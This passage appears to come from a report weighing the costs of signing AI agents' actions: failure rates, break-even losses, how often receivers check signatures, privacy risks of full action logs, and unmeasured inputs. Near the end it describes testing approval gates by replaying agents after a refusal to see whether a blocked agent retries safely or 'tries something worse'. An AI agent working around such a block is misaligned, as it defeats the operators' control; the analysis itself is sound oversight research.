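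At a failure rate of 1%, the total cost would be about $14,600 a year for signing only releases and $24,550 for signing everything, which is more than the cost of not signing at all. The risk of wrong grades would also be a weaker reason to sign everything, because the extra signatures would be worth their cost only if the operator had misgraded at least about one in 400 routine actions.

Local keys and stored copies of public keys can keep agents working through some outages, but other designs add new ways to fail. Under Ganesan's proposal, a break in the chain of action records revokes the agent's credential, so a fault in record-keeping could stop an agent whose key is still secure.

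Signatures prevent losses only if someone checks them. Rajagopalan and Rao's security proof assumes that the checking software runs correctly at each boundary. If only some receivers check, the benefit shrinks while the key system costs the same. In the example, receivers would have to check signatures on about 62% of payments, or 48% of releases, for the benefit of signing to cover its cost. Unchecked signatures may still serve as evidence later, but an operator shouldn't count that as a prevented loss.

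Full records can also expose private activity. An employee might ask the search agent about parental leave, addiction treatment or how to report a manager. Ganesan's authenticator would have access to every request the agent makes to a service, and the permanent record that Arbel and colleagues consider an advantage could keep such a search traceable for years. If these records had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year and a leak would cost $100,000, the expected loss would be $100 a year, almost twice what signing could save for this agent.

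The manufacturer's ordinary logs may already contain the same searches, and if so, signing adds only part of that risk. The operator could also reduce the risk by signing a hash and deleting the text after a month. But both measures take work, and signing ordinary searches has almost no benefit to justify it.

These objections seem decisive for the search agent. For the code agent, signing everything is better if the system blocks fewer than about one routine action in 50,000, ignoring any mistakes in the risk grades. The payment agent has so few routine actions that its operator could reasonably choose whichever rule is easier to maintain.

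### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has published a value of *p* for agents. Xu and colleagues write that no closed insurance claims for AI agents exist yet, so they based the size of losses on public incidents. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 sample labels, which supports the labeling rules but not the dollar amounts. Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated the parameters of their formula either, and suggest starting with the harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment.

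Fraud statistics help estimate *L* but not *p*. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. The total doesn't show how many payments went through safely, and CyberScoop notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. It also doesn't show how much of the loss signing would have prevented. Often an authorized employee is deceived into sending the money, so the payment would have a valid signature.

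A single company can't measure *p* because, at the assumed rate, its payment agent would have only one preventable loss about every eight years. It would take 83 such companies to produce ten of these losses in a year. AI companies could help by counting how many actions agents take. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and looked at whether agents' actions were risky. To estimate *p*, researchers would also need to know which actions caused losses and which of those losses signing would have prevented.

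The failure rate is easier to measure, but published tests are far too small to measure it precisely. Sambrook and Sovio's software keystore made 180 signatures without an error, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.65%. In the first worked example, that rate would raise the break-even loss from $210 to about $330,000. In the three-agent example, it would make signing a loss for the payment agent. Their full set of checks let through all 10 legitimate tasks that the models attempted, but 10 tasks are too few to rule out a failure rate of 25%.

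An operator could get a better estimate by checking signatures for a trial period without rejecting anything, and counting the valid requests that would have failed. About 300,000 requests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that *f* is below one in 100,000. The search agent makes that many in 11 days, but the code agent would need 18 months. The trial would miss failures that happen only under heavier load, as with the shared chip.

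*agent-risk* (2026) shows how an operator might also estimate the cost of a block. It tests approval gates by restarting agents from saved points in recorded tasks and observing what they do after a refusal. Its estimates of the chance of harm were within 0.015 of the results from live runs, and the reruns took 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live. A similar test could show whether an agent retries safely, gives up or tries something worse after its request is blocked, which would help estimate *D*. It couldn't measure *p*, because an error of 0.015 is 1,500 times the assumed value of one in 100,000.
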